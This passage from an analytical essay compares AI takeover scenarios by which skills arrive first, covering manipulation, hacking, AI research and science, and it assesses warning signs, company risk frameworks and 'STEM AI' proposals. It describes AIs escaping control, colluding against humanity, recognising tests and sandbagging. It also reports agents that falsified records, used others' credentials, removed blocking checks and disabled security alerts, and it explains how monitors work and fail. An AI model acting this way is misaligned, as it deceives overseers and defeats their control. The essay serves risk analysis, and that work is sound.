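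The AI would eventually need to make new chips, which currently requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Byrnes replies that people designed that supply chain to be cheap, not simple. An AI with plenty of time could use slower machines that are much easier to build, and make up for their slowness by building a huge number of them.

His main critic in the discussion expected the power grid to collapse within days, and the AI to run out of electricity within two weeks. On this view, an AI attempting a takeover could kill people easily, but would need months or years to automate enough of the economy to do without them. When the critic realised that the imagined AI didn't depend on the grid, he accepted that it could rebuild industry "painfully and slowly". That is a large concession, but it leaves open how likely such a recovery would be.

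Other sceptics think the robots would wear out first. Each generation built from scrap might be less precise than the last, and building it would wear down the older robots. In a simple model, each robot keeps building others until it breaks down for good, with a chance *q* of breaking down before it finishes the next one. If *q* is below one half, the chance that a population starting with *n* robots eventually dies out is (*q*/(1 − *q*))ⁿ. If *q* is one half or more, the population always dies out eventually.

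| Chance that a robot breaks down first | Die-out with 2 robots at the start | With 10 robots | With 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 0.02% | Almost 0% |
| 45% | 67% | 13% | Almost 0% |
| 50% or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Starting with more robots protects against bad luck, but not against robots that usually fail before they can replace themselves. Byrnes expects a real AI to have many robots in different places, and he does not claim that a single one would get much done. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on robot quality falling from one generation to the next faster than the AI can improve its methods.

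Computing power matters just as much. Byrnes believes that human-level intelligence needs few chips, and he acknowledges that his argument could fail if it needs many. If 100 million usable chips survived, they could control 100 million robots at one chip each, but only 10,000 robots at 10,000 chips each. Electricity would be an even tighter limit. If each robot needed 10,000 chips drawing 700 watts each, controlling one robot would take the average output of about 100,000 rooftop solar panels. It is plausible that an AI could run on a single panel only if future AI becomes far more efficient than the large models of 2026.

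Byrnes probably shows that an AI would not need a complete copy of the human economy before it attacked. But an AI that cared about surviving would have a strong reason to wait, since every extra robot and power plant would reduce its risk, and waiting would give people more time to notice. Dependence on the human economy offers no protection from an AI that doesn't plan for its own survival, or from a human attacker who doesn't think about what happens afterwards.

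### Manipulation first

An AI that excelled at manipulation but not at engineering could not replace the people it influenced. It would still need them to run power stations, factories and armies, so it would have a strong reason to keep them alive. The likely catastrophe is political, with the AI, or whoever controls it, gradually coming to decide what governments and companies do.

Byrnes compares this with Joseph Stalin, who became dictator of the Soviet Union with ordinary human intelligence and charisma. People could have arrested Stalin, just as they could switch off an AI, but they did not do so in time. Byrnes's critic answers that Stalin took years, already held a powerful office and took over a state that others had built, but still expects a successful AI takeover to look much like Stalin's rise. Both accounts suggest a slow process in which an AI builds alliances and people have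 many chances to refuse, without knowing which will be the last.

An AI might find someone to run errands by approaching thousands of people, but to rule a country it would need the cooperation of particular people. *Dimensional Characterization* compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition won 44% of the vote in March of that year, up from 36%, but the army overthrew him in September. An AI that had won over the voters could also be overthrown if it lacked the generals' support.

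Officials might also hand over power without any manipulation. Sotala describes a "gradual takeover" in which companies and governments leave more and more decisions to AI systems because they are useful and profitable. People know this is risky, but by then too much depends on the systems. An AI could gain control this way while officially only an adviser, because no manager would want to risk their job by ignoring advice that had never been wrong. Sotala's example is a strategy AI at Google that nudges the company towards dominance and writes obscure code that sabotages other AI projects. In that story, strategy and hacking come first, and charm matters very little.

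*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose control without any single big advance in AI and without any hostile AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in these roles, governments and companies would have less reason to respond to what people want. The argument doesn't assume that AI masters capabilities in a particular order, only that it becomes good enough at a wide range of jobs. People could lose control this way even if AI never became especially persuasive, though a superhuman persuader could speed up the process.

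*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that accounts like this assume AI keeps improving without interruption. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, they would keep much of their bargaining power. A gradual process can also end abruptly. Fast automated systems took over much of US stock trading over several years, but in the "flash crash" of 2010 the market lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered most of it in less than half an hour.

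A small group could also use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, argued in 2025 that AI could remove this obstacle by doing these people's work while staying loyal to one leader. AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast published in April 2025, includes an ending in which a committee of company leaders and officials controls a superintelligence. The committee happens to use this power fairly well, but AI 2027 warns that a ruler with fully loyal AIs could ignore the law, the public and even former allies.

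Such a coup depends less on persuasion than on skills that replace people, such as administration, military planning and control of weapons. If manipulation came first, the plotters would still need human soldiers and would have to persuade or deceive them. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly governments would respond to the possibility. That response would be weaker if the plotters already ran the government.

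### Hacking and AI research first

An AI that could only hack could do damage very quickly, but people would probably recover, because it could harm them only through the machines it reached. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2010, reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges and may have set the programme back, but did not end it.

This could change as the world connects more machines that can kill. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a computer virus with enough AI to adapt to different kinds of hardware and trick people into installing it. It would not have to be generally intelligent or able to improve itself. How many people it could kill would depend on how many vehicles, drones and robots it could control, or on whether it could reach a few extremely powerful weapons. As robots spread, AI would therefore need less hacking skill to be dangerous. A long delay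 before superintelligence would give people more time to work on safety, but it would also let more of this hardware accumulate.

If an AI masters AI research first, the catastrophe takes a different form, because the AI can use that skill to gain the ones it lacks. AI 2027 describes one version in detail. In the ending where the leading American company, OpenBrain, keeps racing ahead, a system called Agent-4 becomes superhuman at AI research while secretly pursuing its own goals. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 60 times human speed, and they design a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. Agent-5 is even better at AI research and can quickly teach itself to exceed the top experts in other fields.

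Agent-5 gains political influence next. By December 2027, it is advising senior officials and members of Congress, most of whom talk to it for hours every day. It could perhaps attempt an open coup at this point, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it works within the existing system. AI 2027 deliberately avoids giving it the power to talk anyone into anything, and says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. It succeeds mainly because it is useful and because officials fear falling behind China. In this scenario, an AI with only ordinary social skill could gain political power if its research skill made it valuable enough.

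Robots come after politics, when Agent-5 manages human workers as they build new factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The final attack, with biological weapons, comes in mid-2030. The scenario puts the last realistic chance of human control in December 2027, so people live for about two and a half years without it. For most of that time their lives improve. Diseases disappear, poverty ends, and each month without a disaster makes people trust the AI more.

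*My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks that might slow AI progress itself, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that might slow AI's effect on the economy, such as the time it takes to build factories and for regulators to make decisions. In AI 2027, software improves extremely fast while industry takes years to catch up, so an AI could be superhuman at nearly everything and still depend on people.

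The faster a robot economy could grow, the sooner that dependence would end. AI 2027 points out that a car factory today produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and suggests that a fully automated economy could double in size about once a year. At that rate, an economy that began at 1% of the size of the human one would take nearly seven years to match it. If it doubled every month, it would take less than seven months. In the scenario, the AI shortens the wait by converting existing factories and trading with people, which is easier for an AI that has permission than for one in hiding.

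In Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a fictional AI called Sable also depends on people at first. It escapes its developer's control, acquires money and computers, and uses human helpers who mostly don't know whom they are working for. It can't kill everyone yet, because people keep its computers running. Instead it causes an epidemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for treatment, and the shortage of workers gives society a reason to build robots. Sable develops general reasoning and software skills first, then some skill in manipulation and biology, and the most advanced physical technology last.

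This route is slower than the one in *AGI Ruin*, where nanotechnology lets an AI stop depending on people almost at once. The story shows that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on the faster route, though not that they have given it up, since they offer Sable as an illustration and not a prediction. Anyone who rejects rapid nanotechnology still has to explain why an AI taking the slower route would fail.

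### All the skills together, and Christiano's objection

If the skills arrived together, an AI would have fewer weaknesses for people to exploit. It could hack its way out of confinement, persuade or pay the helpers it needed, and design its own weapons and industry. Sotala calls the best-known version "the classic takeover". In it, an AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers, improves itself, escapes to the internet, gathers resources in secret and strikes once it is sure to win. *AGI Ruin* describes something similar. In both versions, people might not notice any attack before the final one.

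Christiano objects that weaker AIs would have changed the situation long before one could overpower humanity with nanotechnology. They would either "kill humans in more boring ways" or have already transformed human research. He thinks developers will keep training AI to do impressive things, so an AI able to build nanotechnology would follow others that had done something slightly less impressive. Some of those earlier systems might be dangerous, and others might help people prepare.

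Christiano objects to the proposed route to disaster, but he agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that this might happen through an abrupt "coup" with little opportunity to resist. He also thinks AI may go from only doing research to controlling robot armies everywhere in less than a year. The more boring routes could still kill everybody, but they would depend less on a single decisive invention and would probably give people a few more chances to notice that something was wrong.

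How many chances people get to learn from a weaker danger depends on how much each new AI improves on the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI becomes dangerous through biology at capability level 120 and through nanotechnology at level 400. If each generation of AI gained 20 points, there would be 14 generations between the two thresholds, and people would almost certainly face a biological danger first. If AI jumped from 110 to 410 in one generation, it would pass both thresholds at once, and nobody would have experience of the weaker danger. Christiano expects gradual improvement, while Yudkowsky thinks large jumps are likely.

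Another critic of Yudkowsky argues that earlier technologies would have transformed the world by the time an AI could build advanced nanotechnology. People would have foreseen many of the possible attacks and had years to prepare for them. In one exotic example, some people might by then exist as software, which a biological virus could not infect. On this view, Yudkowsky wrongly imagines technology from the distant future being used against a society with today's defences.

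A defender of Yudkowsky replied that nobody has a theory of how much ability a given investment in AI will produce. Forecasters who don't know when a jump will come may average over the possible dates and predict a smooth curve, but actual progress could still be very uneven. This reply shows that gradual progress isn't guaranteed, but it gives no reason to expect a jump large enough to skip every earlier danger.

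The argument about defences also has a weakness, because inventing a defence, such as a vaccine, is much easier than giving it to everyone. Governments tend to pay for protection against dangers they have already experienced, so an earlier, smaller attack would do more to improve defences than a general improvement in technology would. Christiano is not confident that people would respond well even to a recognised danger, and says the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence.

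Christiano also writes that earlier, well-behaved AI systems could use up the "free energy" that a hostile one would need to grow explosively. For example, if defenders had already used AI to find most software flaws and buy up the spare computing power, a hostile AI would have less to steal. If AI excels at hacking and research first, it could start this work early, but AI that excels mainly at persuasion would do little to secure anyone's computers.

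### AIs that act early and fail

An AI might attack long before it is likely to win. In Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario, many organisations build systems with dangerous skills but modest overall ability. Each AI suspects that a rival may soon become more powerful, so it acts at once despite its poor chances. People eventually contain all the AIs, but only after catastrophic damage. This scenario requires just one crucial capability, so it fits a world in which AI skill at hacking or biology becomes dangerous well before other AI skills do.

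An AI might act now, even if it would be more capable later, because a rival could act first. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success now and would have a 40% chance in a year, but there is a 90% chance that a rival acts before then and ruins its plan. Waiting then gives it only a 4% chance. If ten AIs reasoned this way, each with an independent 5% chance, there would be a 40% chance that at least one succeeded. If each attempt also had a 20% chance of killing ten million people, the chance of at least one such disaster would be 89%.

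In practice the attempts would not be independent. After the first attack, governments would probably restrict or shut down other AIs, which would reduce the number of further attempts but also give the remaining ones a reason to hurry.

AI 2027 suggests that rival AIs might not always act in desperation. In its scenario, American and Chinese AIs with different goals secretly make a deal against humanity because fighting each other would be risky for both. To make such a deal, both AIs must be able to negotiate, keep secrets and verify each other's promises. Two AIs that excelled only at biology or hacking might lack those skills, so an AI with one narrow strength may be more likely to strike early than one with broad abilities.

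Deals would also be harder to reach among more AIs. Four AIs have six relationships to manage, compared with one for two AIs, and any of the four might break an agreement first. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises the AI 2027 story because several companies, rather than one, seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only a month behind. An AI that waited a year to improve its chances would therefore give its rivals time to catch up or overtake it.

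A failed attack could still make a later one more likely to succeed. Sotala points out that a disaster can weaken institutions and make it harder for governments to cooperate and plan ahead. If an early attack by a hacking AI left several countries in chaos, the next AI would need less capability to become dangerous. But the first attack could persuade governments to take the threat seriously while they still had time to act. Which effect was stronger would depend largely on how much damage the first attack did before people stopped it.

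## Warning signs under each order

A warning sign is an event or measurement that shows a dangerous capability approaching before it can cause a catastrophe. An example would be a small break-in by an AI that could not yet manage a large one. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how many such signs people would get, and their disagreement applies to every order.

### Whether weaker versions would show first

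If training favours impressive results, as Christiano argues, weaker versions of a dangerous skill would appear first. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he also thinks there may be no "fire alarm", and that people may not agree about the danger until AI already poses a meaningful yearly risk to humanity's survival.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect fewer warning signs. First, some problems may appear only at dangerous levels of capability, because an AI cannot seriously consider overthrowing its developers until it has a real chance of success. Second, an AI that understands its situation can choose what people see, including how clever it seems. He guesses that deliberate deception might appear about midway through the list of problems, in which case around half of them would first appear after AI had begun to deceive people.

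Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, go on to study the other problems. If they fail, he argues, people lose anyway. This is a fair answer about the overall chance of making AI safe, but it also means that warning signs are not independent, because unsolved deception could hide most of them at once.

The earlier threshold model can show what is at stake. Suppose a sign appears when a skill seems to have reached level *s*, the skill becomes dangerous at level *h*, and it grows by *r* points a year. The AI hides *u* points of its ability, and people take *t* years to notice the sign and respond. The time they have left is then

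(*h* − *s* − *u*)/*r* − *t*

With invented values of 90 for *s* and 120 for *h*, the results are:

| Growth per year (*r*) | Hidden ability (*u*) | Delay (*t*) | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | None | 18 months |
| 20 | 0 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 20 | 15 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 40 | 15 | 6 months | Six weeks too late |

Christiano's argument is about the gap between *s* and *h*, while Yudkowsky expects *u* to be large and *r* to jump. Both could be partly right, because a weaker version might appear well before the dangerous one but seem much weaker than it was.

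### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, looked for such a difference in six models on long tasks where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a difference of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

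The models often recognised the tests. In their written reasoning, they mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved performance substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made performance substantially worse.

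The test measured whether agents respected warnings. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed this, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick.

These results count against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's worry, since the models looked less safe in tests than they were in use. They also show how the worry could come true, because the models adapted to their predictions of what the examiners wanted, and a model that predicted this better could look safer than it was. Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

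The study also measured how models chose to behave, not what they could do. To hide a dangerous skill, a model would have to deliberately fail a test of it, which researchers call sandbagging. Training discourages sandbagging less for manipulation than for programming, because developers rarely reward manipulation directly.

Tests can still be useful if models recognise most of them. Suppose a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, and that it has a 16% chance of not suspecting each one, close to the lowest rate in the study. Twenty independent tests would then have a 97% chance of catching it. This estimate is optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and because similar tests are likely to fail together. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. However,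 models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped to compare models.

The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both men. It was the kind of early, limited version of a dangerous skill that Christiano predicts, but the agents also tried to falsify the evidence. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR found successful alterations, all of them small, in about 7% of the agents' records it evaluated. The agents expected an automatic scorer to read the records and were trying to fool it, not the investigators. An AI could use the same methods on investigators.

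OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour in its models. According to Infobae, these audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. Researchers can therefore study some forms of deception before they are catastrophic, as Christiano says. Yudkowsky doubts that the remedies would still work on a much more capable AI.

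### Signs for each skill

The table rates eight possible signs. Lead time is the time between a sign and the first possible catastrophe, assuming the AI does not hide its ability and progress does not suddenly speed up. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Skill | Sign | Who could see it | Lead time | Risk of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Experts achieve much more with AI than without | AI companies, outside testers | Months to years | Medium |
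| Science | Projects need far fewer rounds of experiments | Laboratories, their funders | Months to years | Medium |
| Science | Unexplained laboratory orders | Suppliers, automated laboratories | Weeks to months | High |
| Hacking | AI gains access that nobody authorised | AI companies, the victims | Hours to months | Low with monitoring, high without |
| AI research | AI progress speeds up | AI companies, assessors inside them | Months | Medium |
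| Manipulation | Trials find lasting changes in behaviour | Researchers | Months to years | High |
| Manipulation | People report strange requests | Police, banks, online platforms | Weeks to months | High |
| Manipulation | Officials stop overruling AI advice | Colleagues, auditors | Unclear | Very high |

### Signs in physical science

The amount AI helps experts is probably the most useful early warning sign in biology, because experts can turn good advice into results sooner than novices can. Anthropic tried to measure this in an exercise with six teams, but no team worked without AI. A better test would give similar problems to experts with and without AI, and repeat the comparison for each new model. A sharp rise in the difference between the two groups would be a warning sign even if novices still gained little.

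The risk levels that companies set for their models can also serve as warning signs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second matches the company's "High" level, at which a model could help novices with known threats. At the third, a model can help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or carry out the whole process through connected equipment with no person involved. If a model reached the second level well before any model reached the third, people would have some warning. But models don't have to reach the levels in that order, since an AI might help experts with new designs before it could guide novices through basic laboratory work.

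A drop in the number of experiments that projects need would be a better sign of progress in nanotechnology. If projects that used to need 20 rounds of testing began to need two, the share of the work that AI cannot accelerate would be falling fast. Laboratories and their funders could see this in their own records. A company might keep it secret for commercial reasons, although it would probably want to advertise the resulting products.

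Laboratory orders are a later warning sign, and they are easy to misread because nearly all of them are innocent. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of which are dangerous. A screening system that flags 99% of dangerous orders and 1% of innocent ones would flag about 10,000 innocent orders along with the ten dangerous ones. Only about one warning in a thousand would be real, and busy staff might start to dismiss the warnings. Suppliers could reduce false alarms by checking whether a flagged customer has a laboratory and a believable reason for the order. Unless they shared their records, they might miss a pattern of orders spread across several companies.

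### Signs in hacking and AI research

Computers can record everything that happens on them, so hacking leaves better evidence than most other skills, though someone still has to look at it. Henry quotes OpenAI as saying that the monitoring it later introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. A day is enough time to stop a test, though much too short to pass a law or redesign a model.

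OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes that monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

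The system uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors, so a company in a close race has a reason to cut back on monitoring. Even good monitoring can fail for ordinary reasons. Infobae reports that an OpenAI agent turned off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent took this instruction to include the alerts.

Warning signs are harder for outsiders to recognize. A company may not know whether a person or an AI broke into its systems. Hugging Face did not know at first. The AI's developer may know, but has commercial and legal reasons to say little. Requiring both to report break-ins to the same authority would make it easier to match their reports.

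Faster AI research is a warning sign for every skill, because it would shorten the lead times of all the others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives two indicators of the most dangerous level. The early one is an AI that is superhuman as a research scientist. The later one is a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

The second indicator would come very late. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm a fivefold acceleration, its models would by then have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic uses a different baseline, so it is not directly comparable, but it shows that researchers can detect a smaller acceleration if a company lets them see the evidence. Four outside groups gained some access of this kind at OpenAI in November 2026, according to thezvi's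 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### A sign for all the skills at once

If the skills arrived together, warning signs for individual skills might appear too close together to help. A general measure of AI progress might work better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a short piece of text). Lower is better. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for its models on a fixed sample of its own code. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4's average uncertainty was about the same as that of a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

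Pachocki thinks that new capabilities may appear between 0.70 and 0.68 on the perplexity measure, which is about the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens, but he doesn't know which ones. Yudkowsky responded, in a remark thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. This is a good reason not to expect perplexity to show the order in which capabilities will appear. According to the same post, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little on this measure because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a company watching only perplexity would have missed most of that progress.

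### Signs of manipulation

Trials that measure whether a model's influence lasts would provide the most direct evidence. The effects measured so far have mostly faded within months. A new model whose effect on behaviour was still strong after six months would be a serious warning sign. But such a trial would take at least six months, and by then the developer would probably have released a better model. Researchers also can't ethically test the most worrying behaviour, such as betraying an employer.

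Reports of solicitation, in which an AI asks somebody to do something improper, could arrive sooner. But if the reports went to many banks, police forces and websites, each would see a single odd message that resembled ordinary fraud, unless somebody collected and compared the reports. People might rarely report requests that looked harmless.

Another sign would be officials who no longer overrule an AI's advice. The difficulty is that good advice produces the same sign. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and that officials catch 70% of its mistakes and never reject correct advice. They overrule it 7% of the time. This could fall to 1.4% for two very different reasons:

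| | AI's advice is wrong | Officials catch | Officials overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 70% of mistakes | 7% of advice |
| The AI gets better | 2% | 70% of mistakes | 1.4% of advice |
| The officials stop checking | 10% | 14% of mistakes | 1.4% of advice |

An auditor who saw only the last column could not tell whether the AI's advice had improved or the officials had stopped questioning it. One solution is to plant mistakes in the advice and count how many the officials catch, much as some airports test their staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Another is to ask officials to write down their own decisions before they see the AI's advice. If the advice changed their minds more and more often without improving their decisions, the AI would be gaining unwarranted influence.

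### Why manipulation is the hardest to notice

People have to judge every warning sign, and an AI skilled at manipulation could distort their judgment. It might persuade the official investigating it that it is harmless, whereas a dangerous virus has no such effect on the biologist studying it. The better the AI became at manipulation, the less anyone could rely on the people who had dealt with it most, who would otherwise be the best witnesses.

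Many witnesses help only if they judge independently. Suppose ten people work with an AI, and each has a 30% chance of noticing that it is manipulating them. The chance that at least one notices is 97%. If the AI wins the complete trust of eight of them, the chance drops to 51%. If all ten rely on the same summary of the AI's behaviour and can't notice anything it leaves out, the chance may be as low as 30%. If only one person notices, they must still convince the other nine, who have been hearing the AI's side for months.

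Manipulation also lacks an obvious moment of harm, whereas a break-in puts an intruder where it should not be and an epidemic fills hospitals. A minister who follows an AI's bad advice may simply have made a mistake, and she has not yet been harmed if the AI gives her good advice to win her trust. Many users would sincerely defend the AI, as GPT-4o users did when OpenAI replaced that model.

An AI that excelled at manipulation could also obscure signs of its other skills, for instance by persuading staff that an alert was a false alarm. The best protection is probably to have some investigators work from records and outcomes without talking to the AI. They would still depend on colleagues to act on their findings, and the AI might already have manipulated those colleagues.

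### What the companies track

OpenAI measured persuasion as one of the main risk categories in its *Preparedness Framework* until 15 April 2025, when it removed the category. The revised version tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said that the framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It also argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. It now deals with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

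The framework tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm, and the harm must be severe, impossible with earlier tools, and either immediate or irreparable. A released disease fits these criteria far better than the slow capture of a government, which people could reverse at almost any stage before it was complete. OpenAI also studies "long-range autonomy" without formally tracking it, and this category covers some social skill because it includes deceiving people when an attack requires it.

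OpenAI returned to manipulation in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how it meets new Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation beside hacking, weapons and loss of control, but sets no risk levels for it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. Monitoring might catch a campaign that reached millions of people, but it would be less likely to catch an AI that slowly gained the trust of a few ministers.

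Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. The threshold is useful only if tests can show when a model has crossed it, and a test based on short conversations would probably not be enough. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and its index of AI research, cover two of the other dangers.

OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise its framework but seems not to have done so by early November. Posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version, and the company rated its GPT-6 Cyber model under the existing one, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI did change its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the rules have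 included human agency among five core values since 29 October, so models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI admits that its current models do not fully follow the new version. Such a rule may reduce manipulation, but it does not measure how well a model could manipulate people if it tried.

A threshold also means little if the company can set a loose standard for what counts as safe enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 revision, criticizes the sections on safeguards for not specifying how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

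The coverage fits some of the predicted orders better than others. It is good for hacking, AI research and biology, which suits Christiano's expectation that research comes first. It is poor for nanotechnology, though the need for experiments would probably give people time to add it. The clearest mismatch is with Altman's forecast of early superhuman persuasion, because his company stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk about 18 months after he made it. The two positions are consistent if he thinks even superhuman persuasion would not lead directly to mass harm, but whether it would is disputed.

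In *AI #197*, thezvi warns that a fixed list may also leave out skills nobody has thought of. Requiring capabilities to be measurable has a similar drawback. Skills that are easy to measure are usually easy to train, so the companies are probably watching many of the skills that improve fastest. But lasting influence over a few powerful people is slow and difficult to measure, and a company that waits for a good test before tracking it may not have one when it is needed.

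## Proposals to choose the order on purpose

If developers' choices help set the order, as Christiano argues, developers could try to choose a safer one. The most ambitious proposals are to create an AI that excels at science or engineering but knows almost nothing about people. Others are to keep hazardous science out of an AI's training data, or to use AI to build defences before anyone can build the weapons they protect against.

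### An AI that doesn't know its judges

A human model is an AI's internal representation of how people think, judge and react. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and MIRI, called for more research on AI that works without human models.

Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers aren't certain that it is safe, so they first test it in isolation on data from imaginary cities, including some very odd ones. The designs look reasonable, and the AI supplies arguments and measurements in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these designs more if the AI had no human model, because its main way to make a design look good would be to make it good. An AI that also knows how people judge designs could learn which flaws they overlook, and a bad design that looks good may be easier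 to produce than a good one.

Kumar and Garrabrant call this the problem of independent audits. Suppose that half of an AI's designs are good and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. What their approval is worth depends on how many bad designs they also approve:

| Bad designs that reviewers approve | Share of approved designs that are good |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% |

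In the last row, approval is worthless, because half the designs were good to begin with.

An AI that knows nothing about people can still mislead them by accident, as Kempe did with his flawed proof of the four-colour theorem. Developers can also weaken the audit themselves. If they reject a flawed design, adjust the AI and try again, they may select a version whose flaws they can't see. If they had a 10% chance of approving each bad design, they would have a slightly better than even chance of approving at least one of seven. Kumar and Garrabrant admit this, but consider it a weaker pressure than training an AI directly on human approval.

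They also argue that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". An AI that can predict its overseers' mistakes needs only a small change, perhaps a programming error, to start exploiting them. A bug that reversed an AI's goal would also do much more harm if the AI was meant to satisfy human preferences than if it was meant to solve puzzles.

Garrabrant later gave what he considered a stronger reason. Researchers might learn to tell from an AI's internal activity whether it is thinking about physics or about people. He saw much less hope of telling whether an AI that is thinking about people means to help or manipulate them. If developers ban all thought about people, they only have to detect whether it occurs.

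### STEM AI and a nanotechnology specialist

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of this idea in 2020 under the name "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to make sure its reasoning covered nothing else. Hubinger expected such a model could still bring huge benefits, such as new medicines, and perhaps a decisive strategic advantage that its owners could use to make later AI systems safe.

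Hubinger also argued that a STEM AI couldn't help much with alignment, because its safety depends on not thinking about people, including what they want. It could therefore speed up dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, without making that AI any safer. He also warned that a model confined to science might create other models without that limit.

Yudkowsky made a narrower suggestion in an online exchange with Drexler. He would build an AI that "only thinks about nanotech and the single application of that nanotech", with an alarm that would go off if it thought about AI design, its programmers or any other minds. He thought this much safer than having several AIs watch one another for deception, because those AIs would have to think about minds and deception all the time. He still thought the chances of survival were poor.

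Yudkowsky would end the whole line of research when the alarm went off, rather than stop that train of thought and carry on. A simple calculation supports him. If the alarm had an independent 95% chance of catching each forbidden thought, it would have a 64% chance of missing at least one of 20. Developers who stopped for good at the first alarm would face only about a 5% chance that an earlier forbidden thought had gone undetected.

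Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a broader category, an AI that can't model minds in more detail than its developers permit. To enforce this limit, the developers would need to recognise every attempt to model a person or anything that people influence, which includes most of the economy and much of the Earth's surface. If the AI proposed a new subject every second and people had to approve each one, they would make 86,400 decisions a day.

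### What the AI would have to do without

Most useful tasks reveal something about people. The transit system has to suit its passengers, so the AI needs to know where they want to go and how long they will wait. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even puzzles contain traces of the people who designed them. Rohin Shah, who debated the proposal with Garrabrant, objected that each bit of information about what we want rules out half the things an AI might do, so an AI that does exactly what we want needs a great many bits, and by then it knows a lot about us.

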